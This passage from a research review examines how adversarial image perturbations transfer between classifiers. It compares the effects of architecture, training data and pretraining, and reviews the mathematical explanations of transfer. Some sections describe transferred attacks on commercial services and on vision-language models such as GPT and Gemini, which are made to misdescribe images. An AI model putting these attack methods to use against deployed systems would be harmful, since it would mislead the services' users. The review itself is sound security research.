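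In one test, Naseer and colleagues trained a generator on paintings to fool ResNet-152, then used it to alter ImageNet photographs. The alterations changed VGG-16's classification of 86.95% of the photographs and DenseNet-121's of 75.21%. All three classifiers had been trained on ImageNet, so the result is evidence for cross-model generalisation.

In their main experiments, Naseer and colleagues tested whether a generator trained on one kind of image can produce effective perturbations for another. They changed the generator's training images, whereas the 2013 test changed the classifier's training images. Training a generator on many images also favours patterns that disturb a classifier on almost any image, while a minimal perturbation closely fits one image.

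One experiment came closer to testing transfer between domains. The source classifier was ChexNet, which diagnoses disease from chest X-rays, while the targets were still ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs for which the target's prediction changed, with pixel changes of up to 10/255.

| Target | Random noise | Generator trained on X-rays | Generator trained on comics |
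|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 23.59% | 40.81% | 48.47% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.06% | 22.00% | 33.69% |
| DenseNet-121 | 17.05% | 20.53% | 31.81% |

When both the source classifier and the generator were trained on X-rays, the attack beat noise by 17 points on VGG-19 but by only about four on the other two targets. Raising the limit to 16/255 increased these margins to 28 and about nine points. The generator trained on comics used the same X-ray classifier but did better against every target at both limits, so the choice of the generator's training images also affected the result.

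Even the X-ray classifier, ChexNet, may not have been independent of ImageNet. The original ChexNet starts from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so if Naseer and colleagues used that version, their source model had already been trained on the same photographs as the target models.

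## Experiments that change both, and tests on deployed systems

An attacker rarely knows the architecture or training data of someone else's system, so the source model usually differs from the target in both. Researchers have studied this situation with commercial services and with networks they trained themselves, but they can compare the effects of the two changes only in their own networks. In these controlled experiments, adversarial examples often still transferred when both changed. Whether the change in architecture or in training data weakened transfer more depended on the attack, the size of each change, and probably whether the two models shared their pretraining.

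### How two findings became one word

The word "transferability" later replaced Szegedy and colleagues' separate names for the two kinds of generalisation, and surveys categorised it in ways that obscured the original distinction. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, lists three categories: transfer between different models, between different learning methods, and between models with different tasks. The first category covers both of the 2013 experiments because it includes models trained on the same dataset and models trained on different subsets of it.

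In an earlier survey, *Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) treated training data separately and ranked three kinds of transfer from easiest to hardest for an attacker: between networks of the same architecture trained on different data, between architectures, and between tasks. They credited Szegedy and colleagues only with the finding about training data, and Papernot and colleagues with the finding about architectures, although the 2013 paper reported transfer between models with different numbers of layers.

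Yuan and colleagues gave no success rates to support their order, in which attacks transfer more easily across training sets than across networks. Xie and colleagues' results on object detectors agree with it, because the attack did far more damage after a change of training photographs than after a change of network. The 2013 results on split MNIST data contradict it, because the enlarged perturbations were much more effective after a change of layer widths than after a change of training data.

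Recent papers still combine the two changes. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, define transferability as the ability to mislead models "with varying architectures and training data". Readers can't tell from such a definition whether the evidence behind it comes from changing the architecture, the training data, or both.

### Photographs from two search engines

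Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, again treated the changes separately. They had tried to attack commercial services with transferred examples and realised they did not know what data to train a source model on, so they built a testbed, DUMB. In it, the source and target models can differ in where their training images came from, their architecture, and the balance between classes.

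The testbed has three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, Alecci and colleagues collected 10,000 images through Bing and 10,000 through Google. They trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on each collection at four class balances, from equal numbers to one image of the first class for every four of the second, which gave 72 classifiers. They tried seven computed attacks on every combination of source and target within a task, along with six simple alterations such as blurring, for a total of 12,960 tests.

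Transfer fell most when the source and target had different architectures. On the men-and-women task, the strongest attack, which was designed for transfer, succeeded almost every time in four of the eight combinations of matching and differing conditions. These were apparently the four in which the architectures matched, and in two of them the training images came from different search engines. Success rates were much lower when the architectures differed.

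The simple alterations provide a rough baseline because they don't depend on any source model. They beat the computed attacks in 79 to 101 of 336 comparisons per task, mostly when the source and target networks had different architectures. In those cases, covering part of the picture with a black square sometimes worked better than a perturbation computed on the source network.

The success rates probably also include some images that the target would have misclassified without an attack. Alecci and colleagues attacked only images that the source classified correctly, but they do not mention excluding images that the target already got wrong. The attacks transferred best on the men-and-women task, where the classifiers also made the most mistakes without an attack. Alecci and colleagues concluded that less accurate models are more vulnerable, but these mistakes could account for some of the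 difference.

Pretraining is a more serious problem for the comparison between architecture and data. The paper describes the three networks as models for fine-tuning, which suggests that they were pretrained. If Alecci and colleagues used the standard ImageNet weights, as is usual, any two ResNets started from identical weights, whether they were fine-tuned on Bing or Google images. A ResNet and a VGG would have started from different weights, but both would have been pretrained on the same ImageNet photographs. Any advantage from sharing an architecture would then include the effect of sharing starting weights, and no two networks in the testbed would have entirely separate training data.

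The two collections may also overlap, since two search engines can easily return the same picture. Alecci and colleagues removed duplicates within each collection but do not describe checking for duplicates between them.

Their separate test of the image source compares attacks from Bing-trained classifiers on Google-trained ones with attacks in the other direction. Both groups pair classifiers trained on images from different search engines, so the test does not measure how much this mismatch weakens an attack. That would require a comparison with pairs trained on images from the same search engine. On the men-and-women task, attacks on Google-trained classifiers worked better, which may be partly because those classifiers were less accurate.

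Training sets can differ in class balance as well as in which images they contain. When one class made up only a fifth of the target's training images, the strongest attack easily made the target misclassify images of that class, whatever the class balance of the source's training data. It was much harder to make the target classify images of the common class as the rare one.

### The same framework applied to deepfakes

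Four of the DUMB researchers extended the framework to adversarially trained networks in 2025, under the name DUMBer. Serrano and colleagues applied it to deepfake detectors in January 2026. Their "cross-dataset" cases change only the images under attack, because every detector was trained on FaceForensics++. The table gives success rates for three attacks: PGD, which takes several gradient steps; FGSM, which takes one; and FPBA, which also works on the image's frequencies.

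| Images attacked | Detector tested | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | The source itself | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| FaceForensics++ | Other detectors | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| Celeb-DF-V2 | The source itself | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Celeb-DF-V2 | Other detectors | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

On the familiar FaceForensics++ images, every attack was less effective against other detectors than against the one it was computed on. The drop ranged from about 10 percentage points for PGD to 26 for FPBA. On the unfamiliar Celeb-DF-V2 images, every attack was slightly more effective against other detectors.

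This second result is hard to explain if the perturbations mainly exploit weaknesses of the source, because the source should then make the most mistakes. These rates include ordinary errors, which may account for much of the attack's success on these images. Even without an attack, the detectors' average AUC, which measures how well they rank fakes above genuine images, fell from 95.4% on FaceForensics++ to 79.8% on Celeb-DF-V2.

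Adversarial training also worked much better on familiar images. When the training set included examples from all three attacks and all five detectors, the average success rate of attacks transferred from other detectors fell from 68.7% to 6.2% on FaceForensics++. On Celeb-DF-V2, the rate rose slightly, from 55.8% to 57.0%. A defence against transfer between models can therefore fail when the images change, even if the attacks and source models stay the same.

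### Sixty detectors in matched comparisons

Mamede and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of the two changes, using 60 deepfake detectors that differ in architecture, pretraining and the fakes they were trained on. They used each detector to alter 2,000 fake images, changing each pixel by at most 8/255, and tested the altered images on the other 59 detectors. An attack succeeded if the target classified the original image as fake and the altered one as genuine.

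They used two attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT. AutoAttack here combines two gradient-based methods with a random search. CW-EOT looks for a perturbation that fools the source model by a clear margin, on average, when the image is slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled or made noisy. Both attacks fooled their source models on more than 99% of images on average, so failure on the source models doesn't explain the weak transfer.

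Simple averages would mix the effects, because two detectors with the same architecture may also share their pretraining. Mamede and colleagues therefore measured the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. To measure the effect of architecture, for example, they took sources with ImageNet pretraining that had learned from face swaps, and targets with face-recognition pretraining that had learned from edited faces. They then subtracted the average success rate for pairs with different architectures from the rate for pairs with the same one. They repeated this for every possible setting of the other factors and averaged the differences. The table gives the results in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

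| What source and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Set of fakes used in training | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |
| Broad type of architecture (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |

Under AutoAttack, a shared architecture had by far the largest effect. Under CW-EOT, shared pretraining and shared fakes had the largest effects. Their intervals overlap almost completely, so which is larger is uncertain. The interval for architecture overlaps slightly with both. Mamede and colleagues repeated the analysis after removing each architecture and each set of fakes in turn, and the leading effects under each attack stayed the same.

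All 60 detectors learned from the same genuine images, so their training sets differed only in the kinds of fake they contained. The experiment therefore does not fully test generalisation across training sets. In another respect, the change in training data was larger than in the 2013 paper, since a face swap and an entirely synthetic face differ more than two random samples of handwritten digits do.

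### Pretraining as a third factor

Two networks can share pretraining by learning from the same pretraining images or by starting their final training from the same weights, which requires matching architectures. The DUMB experiment could not separate these influences, but the design of the deepfake experiment gives some idea of their importance.

Mamede and colleagues based their estimate of the pretraining effect on 870 matched settings for each attack. In 750 of these, the source and target had different architectures, so they could not have shared starting weights. Most of the estimated benefit must therefore come from the shared pretraining images, the shared pretraining task, or both. Half of the detectors were pretrained to recognise objects in ImageNet and the other half to tell people's faces apart. The two groups also differed in some training settings and in how they scaled pixel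 values, so the images may not explain the whole effect.

The estimate for architecture is harder to interpret. In 40 of its 90 matched settings, the source and target detectors also started from the same pretrained weights. In the other 50, they had the same architecture but different starting weights. The figures of 22.34 and 13.48 points average over both groups, so the effect of architecture alone could be smaller.

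Pretraining also complicates the meaning of "trained on different data". An engineer may train a target model on private images but start from public weights, and Mamede and colleagues point out that an attacker can start from the same weights. Bortsova and colleagues also found that shared pretraining greatly increased transfer between their retinal classifiers.

Each of the 60 detectors comes from a single training run with the same random seed. The confidence intervals account for differences between detectors, but not for how much a detector would change if retrained. The study also didn't test random noise, which might cause a detector to misclassify an image it had only just classified correctly. This could matter because the detectors' average AUC was only 75.3% on a mixture of all kinds of fake (chance is 50%).

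### Comparison with the 2013 rankings

For the enlarged perturbations of 2013, the training data clearly mattered more than the layer widths. Under AutoAttack, architecture mattered far more than the fakes used in training. Under CW-EOT, the fakes mattered slightly more than architecture, as in the 2013 result but by a much smaller margin.

A likely reason is that the models differ so much. The six deepfake architectures include convolutional networks and transformers, which process images in very different ways. A perturbation that still works when layer widths change could easily fail when the architecture changes this much.

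The choice of attack must also matter, because Mamede and colleagues got different rankings from the same 60 detectors. They suggest that detectors with the same architecture may react similarly to small changes in a particular image, while detectors with similar training data may rely on similar patterns. CW-EOT's perturbations have to survive rotation and shifting, so they can't depend on the exact position of each pixel and may rely more on patterns that several architectures learn from the same data. The study did not test this explanation.

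In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found large differences between the two directions of transfer for particular pairs of models. Mamede and colleagues tested whether transformers were better sources than convolutional networks, whether one kind of pretraining made better sources than the other, and whether it helped to train the source on all kinds of fake. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no statistically significant advantage for any of these groups, so the asymmetry did not reappear as a general rule. Individual pairs can still be asymmetric, since these tests compare averages over large groups.

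The dependence on the attack is a problem for any single measure of how similar two models are. Cox and Bunzel argue that testing a system against every possible source model is infeasible, and they recommend choosing some sources that are similar to the target and some that are not. They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment, which compares how two networks respond internally to the same images. Including both kinds of source is sensible, but one score per pair can't reproduce both rankings that Mamede and colleagues found. A source that looks unpromising for AutoAttack could be good for CW-EOT.

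### Many sources against one target

A single source model chosen at random usually worked poorly. Averaged over all source-target pairs, AutoAttack fooled the target on 7.21% of images and CW-EOT on 19.52%. An attacker with several source models can make a different version of the image on each, and succeeds if any version fools the target.

Mamede and colleagues estimated an upper limit for this strategy. For each target, they excluded every source with the same architecture and every source whose training data contained all of the target's fakes. They counted an image as vulnerable if either attack, run on any remaining source, produced a version that fooled the target. On average, 64.48% of images were vulnerable, compared with 29.71% using AutoAttack alone and 62.59% using CW-EOT alone.

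These figures measure success over many attempts per image, not one. Under these rules, a target that had learned from one kind of fake still had 30 possible sources, and using two attacks with each source gave 60 versions of each image. An attacker would need some feedback from the target to know which version worked. Sixty attempts also make it more likely that an ordinary disturbance will change how a borderline image is classified.

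The rules did not exclude shared pretraining either. Half of the remaining sources had the same kind of pretraining as the target, and this similarity was one of the strongest influences on transfer in the matched comparisons. The sources also shared the target's genuine training images. The 64.48% therefore shows that a defender can't rely on keeping the architecture and the fakes secret, but it does not measure transfer between unrelated models.

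When Mamede and colleagues allowed every detector except the target as a source, the share of vulnerable images rose to 96.37%. A low transfer rate from one source, or even a low average over many, can therefore make a detector seem safer than it is.

### Attacks on cloud services

Companies that sell image recognition usually keep their models and training data private. A successful attack therefore shows that an adversarial example can work despite any differences between the attacker's model and the company's, but not what those differences are. The company may have trained on the same public photographs as the attacker, or started from the same public weights. A failed attack is just as ambiguous, because the service might have a different architecture, different training data or an extra step that resizes or compresses the image.

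Papernot and colleagues gave an early demonstration in another 2016 paper, *Practical Black-Box Attacks*. They attacked handwritten-digit classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, and most of their adversarial examples succeeded. Because they trained their source model on labels obtained from the target, the source learned something about the target, as in Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiment. The result is therefore not a test of two independently trained models.

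Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba Cloud with images made on their own networks. They did not use the services' answers to train these networks. In the main experiment, they applied 180 combinations of source network, training method and attack to 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, which produced 36,000 adversarial images. In a second experiment, they attacked the classification of faces as male or female on three of the services.

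It was hard to tell whether an attack had worked, because each service has its own labels and returns several at once. For one photograph of a baseball, AWS returned "sports" and "sphere" with more confidence than "baseball". Mao and colleagues listed acceptable labels for each class and service, and counted an error if the service returned none of them with enough confidence. They set the required confidence at 50% for Google and AWS but 10% for Baidu and Alibaba, so the error rates can't be used to rank the services fairly.

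| Service | Average error on computed adversarial examples | Error on random noise that Mao and colleagues checked against the source |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4% | 25.4% |

The middle column includes errors that the services would have made on the original photographs. One of the nine attacks was a version of the 2013 L-BFGS method, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. Mao and colleagues found that its perturbations hardly transferred, but their regression implies error rates for this attack of about 18% on Google and 14% on Baidu, compared with about 2% on AWS and Alibaba. If these tiny perturbations had almost no effect, most of the average error rate on Google and Baidu came from mistakes the services would have made without any attack.

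Mao and colleagues also tested random noise. They raised or lowered each pixel by 0.1 at random, repeating this up to 1,000 times until the source model misclassified the altered image. The method used no gradients, but it caused more errors on every service than the computed attacks did on average. They concluded that the total size of a perturbation matters more than the largest change at any one pixel. Many of the computed perturbations were smaller overall, so the comparison doesn't show that noise is the better attack at equal size.

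To judge transfer, the experiment also needed to test noise that had not been checked against the source model. Without that comparison, the results cannot show whether the checked noise exploited a weakness shared by the source model and the service or just made the photographs harder to recognise. Some of the computed attacks' success may also come from making the photographs harder to recognise.

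Mao and colleagues also counted how often each service returned the same wrong label as the source model. On average, this happened for 2.9% to 10.0% of the adversarial images, depending on the service. They took this as evidence that targeted attacks can work on real systems, whereas Liu and colleagues had found that an attacker's chosen label rarely transfers. This evidence is weak because a service could return the correct label alongside the wrong one, and there is no baseline rate for unaltered photographs.

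Pretraining the source on ImageNet had small and contradictory effects. In the object experiment, it lowered the overall error rate by about two percentage points but made the services repeat the source's mistake slightly more often. In the face experiment, it raised the error rate by one or two points. Mao and colleagues concluded that similarity between models is hard to define. But these results are weak evidence about shared pretraining, because nobody outside the companies knew how the targets had been pretrained.

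Single-step attacks generally caused more errors than their multi-step versions, as Su and colleagues had found in laboratory experiments on ImageNet networks. Su and colleagues had also found that examples made on VGG networks transferred unusually well, but here no family of source networks was consistently best.

### Models that describe images

The newest tests use commercial models that give written answers to questions about a picture. The attacker typically chooses a second image and alters the first so that the model describes the second. This is harder than causing just any error. An unaltered photograph would seldom produce the chosen description by chance, so baseline errors matter less than in the tests on cloud services.

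*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), first posted in February, tests attacks on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 as well as open models. Direct transfer was less effective on the commercial models, which the paper attributes to a larger gap between source and target. That gap could include differences in architecture, training data, model size and image processing, which the tests do not separate. Using several source models at once and randomly varying the input strengthened the attacks on the commercial models.

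Targeted attacks can now transfer to a commercial model more than half the time. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026), an attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded 64% of the time when the model answered without reasoning first and 70% when it reasoned at length. The increase is small, but there is no sign that reasoning protected the model. Liu and colleagues' best rate for targeted attacks in 2016 was 46%, although they counted exact class labels rather than descriptions.

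The same altered picture can also mislead models from several companies. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) includes an altered photograph of a panda that GPT, Gemini and Claude models all described as a dog, and one of a pizza that all three described as elephants. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often an image fools all three.

The three models come from different companies and presumably differ in both design and training data, so a mistake they share is more striking than one shared by models trained on different halves of MNIST. But the companies may have trained them on many of the same web images, and the attacker's source models may have learned from those images too. To find out whether shared images or shared design caused the transfer, the developer of one of these models would have to retrain it, changing only the data or only the architecture.

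## Mathematical accounts of why examples transfer

An adversarial example fools a second model if its perturbation points in a direction that model is also sensitive to. Most mathematical accounts therefore explain transfer by a similarity between models, such as similar weights or decision boundaries that lie close together. These accounts explain the transfer of large perturbations fairly well, but they explain the 2013 split-data result less well, because the simplest of them predicts that new training images from the same collection make almost no difference.

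### Rare but everywhere

Szegedy and colleagues ended their paper by asking how a network that classifies new images well can have an adversarial example next to almost every one of them. They suggested that adversarial inputs are so improbable that a test set hardly ever contains one, yet form a set that is "dense (much like the rational numbers)". A number chosen at random between 0 and 1 is almost certainly irrational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, adversarial examples would occupy tiny pockets that random sampling around an image would rarely hit.

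Taken literally, the comparison conflicts with another part of the same paper. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a change in its input. The limits for the eight layers with weights range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. This overall limit is very loose but finite, and the network's normalisation steps add another finite factor. Any image that the network classifies by a clear margin must therefore be surrounded by a small region with no adversarial examples, which would be impossible if adversarial examples formed a dense set.

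The layers' stretch limits also have little to do with transfer. They describe how sensitive one network can be, but transfer depends on whether two networks are sensitive in the same direction. Small limits would guarantee that no adversarial examples exist nearby, while large limits leave open whether any exist. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that this analysis did not attempt to explain why the examples generalise across hyperparameters or training sets.

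### Small changes that add up

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the cause was not extreme nonlinearity but the opposite. Networks behave too much like linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x. Adding a perturbation r gives:

w·(x + r) = w·x + w·r

Suppose that no pixel may change by more than ε. The attacker gets the largest increase by raising every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by ε. If there are d pixels and the average size of a weight is m, then:

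w·r = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = εmd

An adversarial perturbation changes each pixel by ε, but the change in the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel out. If the weights are of similar size, random changes typically shift the score by only about εm√d, where d is the number of pixels and m is the average magnitude of the weights. For an MNIST digit, with 784 pixels, the adversarial perturbation therefore has about 28 times the effect of random noise with the same distortion.

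As the number of pixels d increases, a small perturbation can change an image's classification if its effect on the score grows faster than the margin of an ordinary image. This happens when the evidence for a class is spread thinly over many noisy pixels. A large d alone does not make a classifier vulnerable, because the score of an ordinary image can also grow with d.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers design networks to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. To test the idea, they applied the same method to networks, moving each pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack used in many later studies. It would be exact for a linear classifier with two classes. On MNIST, it produced an error rate of 99.9% in a softmax classifier and 89.4% in a maxout network, whose units each output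 the largest of several weighted sums.

### Broad regions instead of pockets

Under the linear account, the direction of an adversarial perturbation matters much more than the exact point it reaches. Any perturbation works if it is long enough and points at least partly along the gradient of the loss. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the fast gradient sign direction, they found continuous stretches of misclassification. Two models are much more likely to misclassify some of the same points if their errors fill broad regions rather than tiny pockets.

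Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how broad adversarial regions are by counting perpendicular directions that all fool a model. If a perturbation can be k times as long as the shortest one that works, a linear classifier has up to k² such directions (25 for k = 5), or d, the number of input dimensions, if that is smaller. The limit is k² because the gradient's component along each direction must be at least 1/k of the gradient's length, and by Pythagoras the squares of these fractions cannot add up to more than 1.

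On MNIST, with perturbations equivalent to a distortion of up to 0.18, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled one non-convolutional network. About 25 of them also fooled a deeper one. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, they found only 15 directions, and about two of these transferred, but random mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

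They also measured the distance between two networks' decision boundaries. Along the adversarial direction, the source network's boundary was at an average distortion of about 0.059 from the image, and the other network's boundary was only about 0.011 nearer or farther. A perturbation about 20% longer than the minimum would therefore often be enough to fool both. This fits the 2013 result for networks with different layer widths, where minimal perturbations often failed to transfer but nearly all transferred at a distortion of 0.1. The networks in these measurements differed in model but not in training data.

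### Testing the linear account

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples transfer between models because all current networks resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same training set. They attributed transfer between training sets to this linear classifier having roughly the same weights whichever sample it is trained on, "simply because machine learning algorithms are able to generalize".

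They tested the first idea by making adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and feeding them to two shallow models, a softmax classifier and a radial-basis network. The softmax classifier is linear. The radial-basis network should behave much less linearly, because its units respond only to inputs near a stored point.

| Second model | Same wrong class as maxout, all examples that fooled maxout | Same wrong class, when both models were wrong |
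|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| Radial-basis network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

Dividing the first column by the second gives the transfer rates, about 65% for the softmax classifier and 29% for the radial-basis network. The softmax classifier therefore made more mistakes, and its mistakes more often matched the maxout network's, as the linear account predicts.

The radial-basis network's 54.3% is harder to interpret. Random guesses among the nine wrong digits would match only 11% of the time. The network also matched the softmax classifier's wrong class 53.6% of the time, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the network must have a strong linear component. But models that confuse similar digits, such as 4 and 9, would often agree without being linear, and the test had no control for this. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that their hypothesis did not explain all the mistakes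 that transfer.

Another of their experiments comes close to isolating the effect of initial weights. They built an ensemble of twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights and other chance details of training. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the examples made against all twelve networks together. It also misclassified 87.9% of the examples made against just one member, so these must have fooled many of the other eleven as well.

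None of these tests changed the training images, so they left the second half of the explanation untested. It also has a gap, because models can generalise equally well with different weights. For instance, the corners of MNIST images are almost always black, so the weights on those pixels hardly affect accuracy. But an attacker can brighten the corners, and a perturbation that exploits one network's corner weights may do nothing to another.

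### Two classifiers trained on separate samples

A simple example, not intended as a model of MNIST, shows how much transfer the linear account predicts when the training set changes. Each image x has d pixels and belongs to one of two classes, the first centred at +μ and the second at −μ, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel. A classifier's weight vector, w, is the average of n training images after reversing the sign of those from the second class. The classifier assigns x to the first class if w·x is positive.

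The average equals μ plus an error whose squared length is about σ²d/n. A second classifier, trained on n other images, has an independent error that is nearly perpendicular to the first. The dot product of the two weight vectors is therefore about |μ|², while each has a squared length of about |μ|² + σ²d/n. The cosine of the angle θ between them is:

cos θ ≈ |μ|² / (|μ|² + σ²d/n)

Take an image that both classifiers get right and that is the same distance m from both boundaries. The shortest perturbation that changes the first classifier's output has length m and is perpendicular to its boundary. It moves the image only m cos θ towards the second boundary, which leaves it m(1 − cos θ) short, so the second classifier still gets it right. Multiplying the perturbation by k moves the image km cos θ, which is enough to cross the second boundary if k is greater than 1/cos θ.

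With d = 784, n = 30,000, σ = 1 and |μ| = 2, each classifier misclassifies about 2.3% of new images, close to the 2% error rate of the networks in Szegedy et al. (2013). The cosine between the two classifiers' weight vectors is about 0.99, so a perturbation that fools one would typically need to be only 0.7% longer to fool the other.

Real images are not equally far from both boundaries. In this example, noise puts many of them slightly nearer to the second boundary, and about 45% of minimal perturbations would transfer without being enlarged. Enlarging them by two-thirds, roughly as in the 2013 paper, would raise the rate above 99%. For networks of the same design trained on different halves of MNIST, the measured rates were 6% to 8% for minimal perturbations, and 43% and 27% for enlarged ones.

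Sampling error in a simple average is therefore far too small to explain the drop. Under the equal-margin rule, a perturbation enlarged by two-thirds succeeds only if the cosine is above 0.6, and most of the 2013 examples failed. For the cosine to fall to 0.6 with |μ| still at 2, each classifier in the illustration would have to learn from only about 290 images, which would raise its error to 6%. The 2013 networks were accurate but poorly aligned, so the particular training images must have affected the directions in which they were vulnerable much more than their accuracy. A network's gradient also varies from image to image, which leaves more room for disagreement than a single set of weights does.

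### Theorems for shared and separate training sets

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved separate results for models trained on the same training set and models trained on independent training sets. They defined a direction as adversarial if moving an image far enough along it leads to a misclassification, with no limit on the distance.

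Their first result covers all linear classifiers that correctly classify every image in a given training set. One of these is the maximum-margin classifier, a linear support vector machine. Its weight vector w* gives an adversarial direction for every other classifier in the group, at every training image.

The proof is short. Let the training images be xᵢ, with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1. A standard result gives w* = Σαᵢyᵢxᵢ, where no αᵢ is negative and Σαᵢyᵢ = 0. For another classifier with weights w and constant b:

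w·w* = Σαᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ) = Σαᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0

Adding the constant b does not change the sum because Σαᵢyᵢ = 0, and the sum is positive because yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is positive for every image the classifier gets right. Moving an image against w* (or along it, if the label is −1) therefore reduces the other classifier's margin at a steady rate until its prediction changes.

The distance can be very large. Charles and colleagues state that one fixed distance works for every such classifier and every training point, but their formula supports this for only some points. Suppose the positive points are (0, 1) and (10, 2) and the only negative point is (0, −1). The maximum-margin direction is vertical. A classifier with a nearly vertical boundary can also separate the points, but (10, 2) would have to move very far down to cross it.

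Their theorem for independent training sets makes the following assumptions:

- both sets contain n examples drawn independently from the same distribution, and no example is longer than R
- neither weight vector is longer than B
- training on one set is independent of the other
- each classifier is right, with y(w·x) ≥ 1, on at least a share 1 − ρ of its own training examples.

With probability at least 1 − 4/n², a single direction is then adversarial for both classifiers on a large part of both training sets. The number of examples covered in each set is at least:

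(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

This argument relies on generalisation, as Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation did. A classifier that does well on its own sample will probably do well on the other one too. Charles and colleagues discarded every example that either classifier got wrong, which left a combined set that both classify perfectly, so their first theorem applied. The two weight vectors need not be similar.

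For the illustration above, with weight vectors of length 1 and images of length at most 32, the formula's guarantee covers about 7,000 of each 30,000 training images. Both classifiers get about 97% right, so the guarantee is loose. A bigger limitation is that the shared direction depends on both training sets. An attacker who has only the source model and its data cannot compute it, and the theorem does not guarantee that the source's own gradient will transfer. The theorem also sets no limit on distance, so it cannot explain the fall to 43% and 27%.

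Charles and colleagues extended the shared-training-set result to some small neural networks with one hidden layer and no negative output weights. If such a network labels an input negative, moving that input far enough in the direction from any negative training example to any positive one changes its label. The same direction works on linear classifiers, but the maximum-margin direction may fail on the networks. For instance, a network could label a vertical strip negative and everything else positive. Moving an input up or down inside the strip would never change its label, even if "up" were the maximum-margin direction for the training points.

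Their experiments showed a similar asymmetry between the 50 networks mentioned earlier and 50 linear support vector machines, all trained on random samples of 10,000 MNIST images. Examples made on networks often fooled other networks, and they fooled support vector machines clearly more often than noise did. Examples made on support vector machines fooled other support vector machines, but they fooled networks only slightly more often than noise did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks closely resemble linear classifiers. Any two of the random samples shared about 1,700 images on average, so the experiment is a weaker test of transfer to new training data than the 2013 split.

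Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a result that does not depend on architecture or training data at all. They assumed that images come from a generator, a function that turns a list of random numbers into an image. If the numbers change by some distance, the image may change by at most L times that distance. Suppose two classifiers disagree on no more than a share δ of images, and neither assigns much more than half of them to one class. The share of images for which some perturbation no longer than η changes both classifiers' answers is then at least:

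1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²) − 2δ

Two classifiers with 2% error each disagree on at most 4% of images, so at η = 2L the formula gives about 75%. This is because almost every point in a high-dimensional cloud of random points lies close to the edge of any large region. The result covers a change of model, of training data or of both, as long as both classifiers stay accurate. But it counts any change of answer, even if the altered image really belongs to the new class, and it shows only that a shared perturbation exists. Fawzi and colleagues noted that, under their assumptions, small perturbations would fool people too.

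### Gradient alignment

An attacker needs to know whether the perturbation computed on the source will work on the target. Demontis, Melis and colleagues, in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, approached this question by comparing gradients. Let ĝ be the gradient of the source's loss with respect to the pixels, and g the gradient of the target's loss at the same image. For a small perturbation r, the target's loss rises by about r·g. The best perturbation of length ε against the source points along its gradient, so r = εĝ/‖ĝ‖. Substituting this gives:

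increase in the target's loss ≈ ε‖g‖R, where R = ĝ·g / (‖ĝ‖‖g‖)

R, the gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It can't exceed 1, so the increase is at most ε‖g‖, the same as from a direct attack on the target. Transfer therefore depends on the length of the perturbation, the sensitivity of the target and the alignment of the gradients. The formula applies to both a change of model and a change of training data, since either can lower R.

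Treating the loss as linear is only a first-order approximation, and it failed in an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues. Their adversarially trained network had an error of 17.9% on examples made directly against it, but 19.6% on examples made against an ordinary network. If the loss were linear over the size of the perturbation, the transferred attack could not have been stronger than the direct one.

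Demontis and colleagues measured gradient alignment in the experiment on MNIST eights and nines described earlier. Pairs with better-aligned gradients had more similar perturbations, and transferred attacks on them came closer to matching the success of direct attacks. Both correlations were statistically significant, and an experiment on Android malware confirmed the main findings. Because every pair differed in training data and most also differed in model, the results don't show which difference reduced the alignment.

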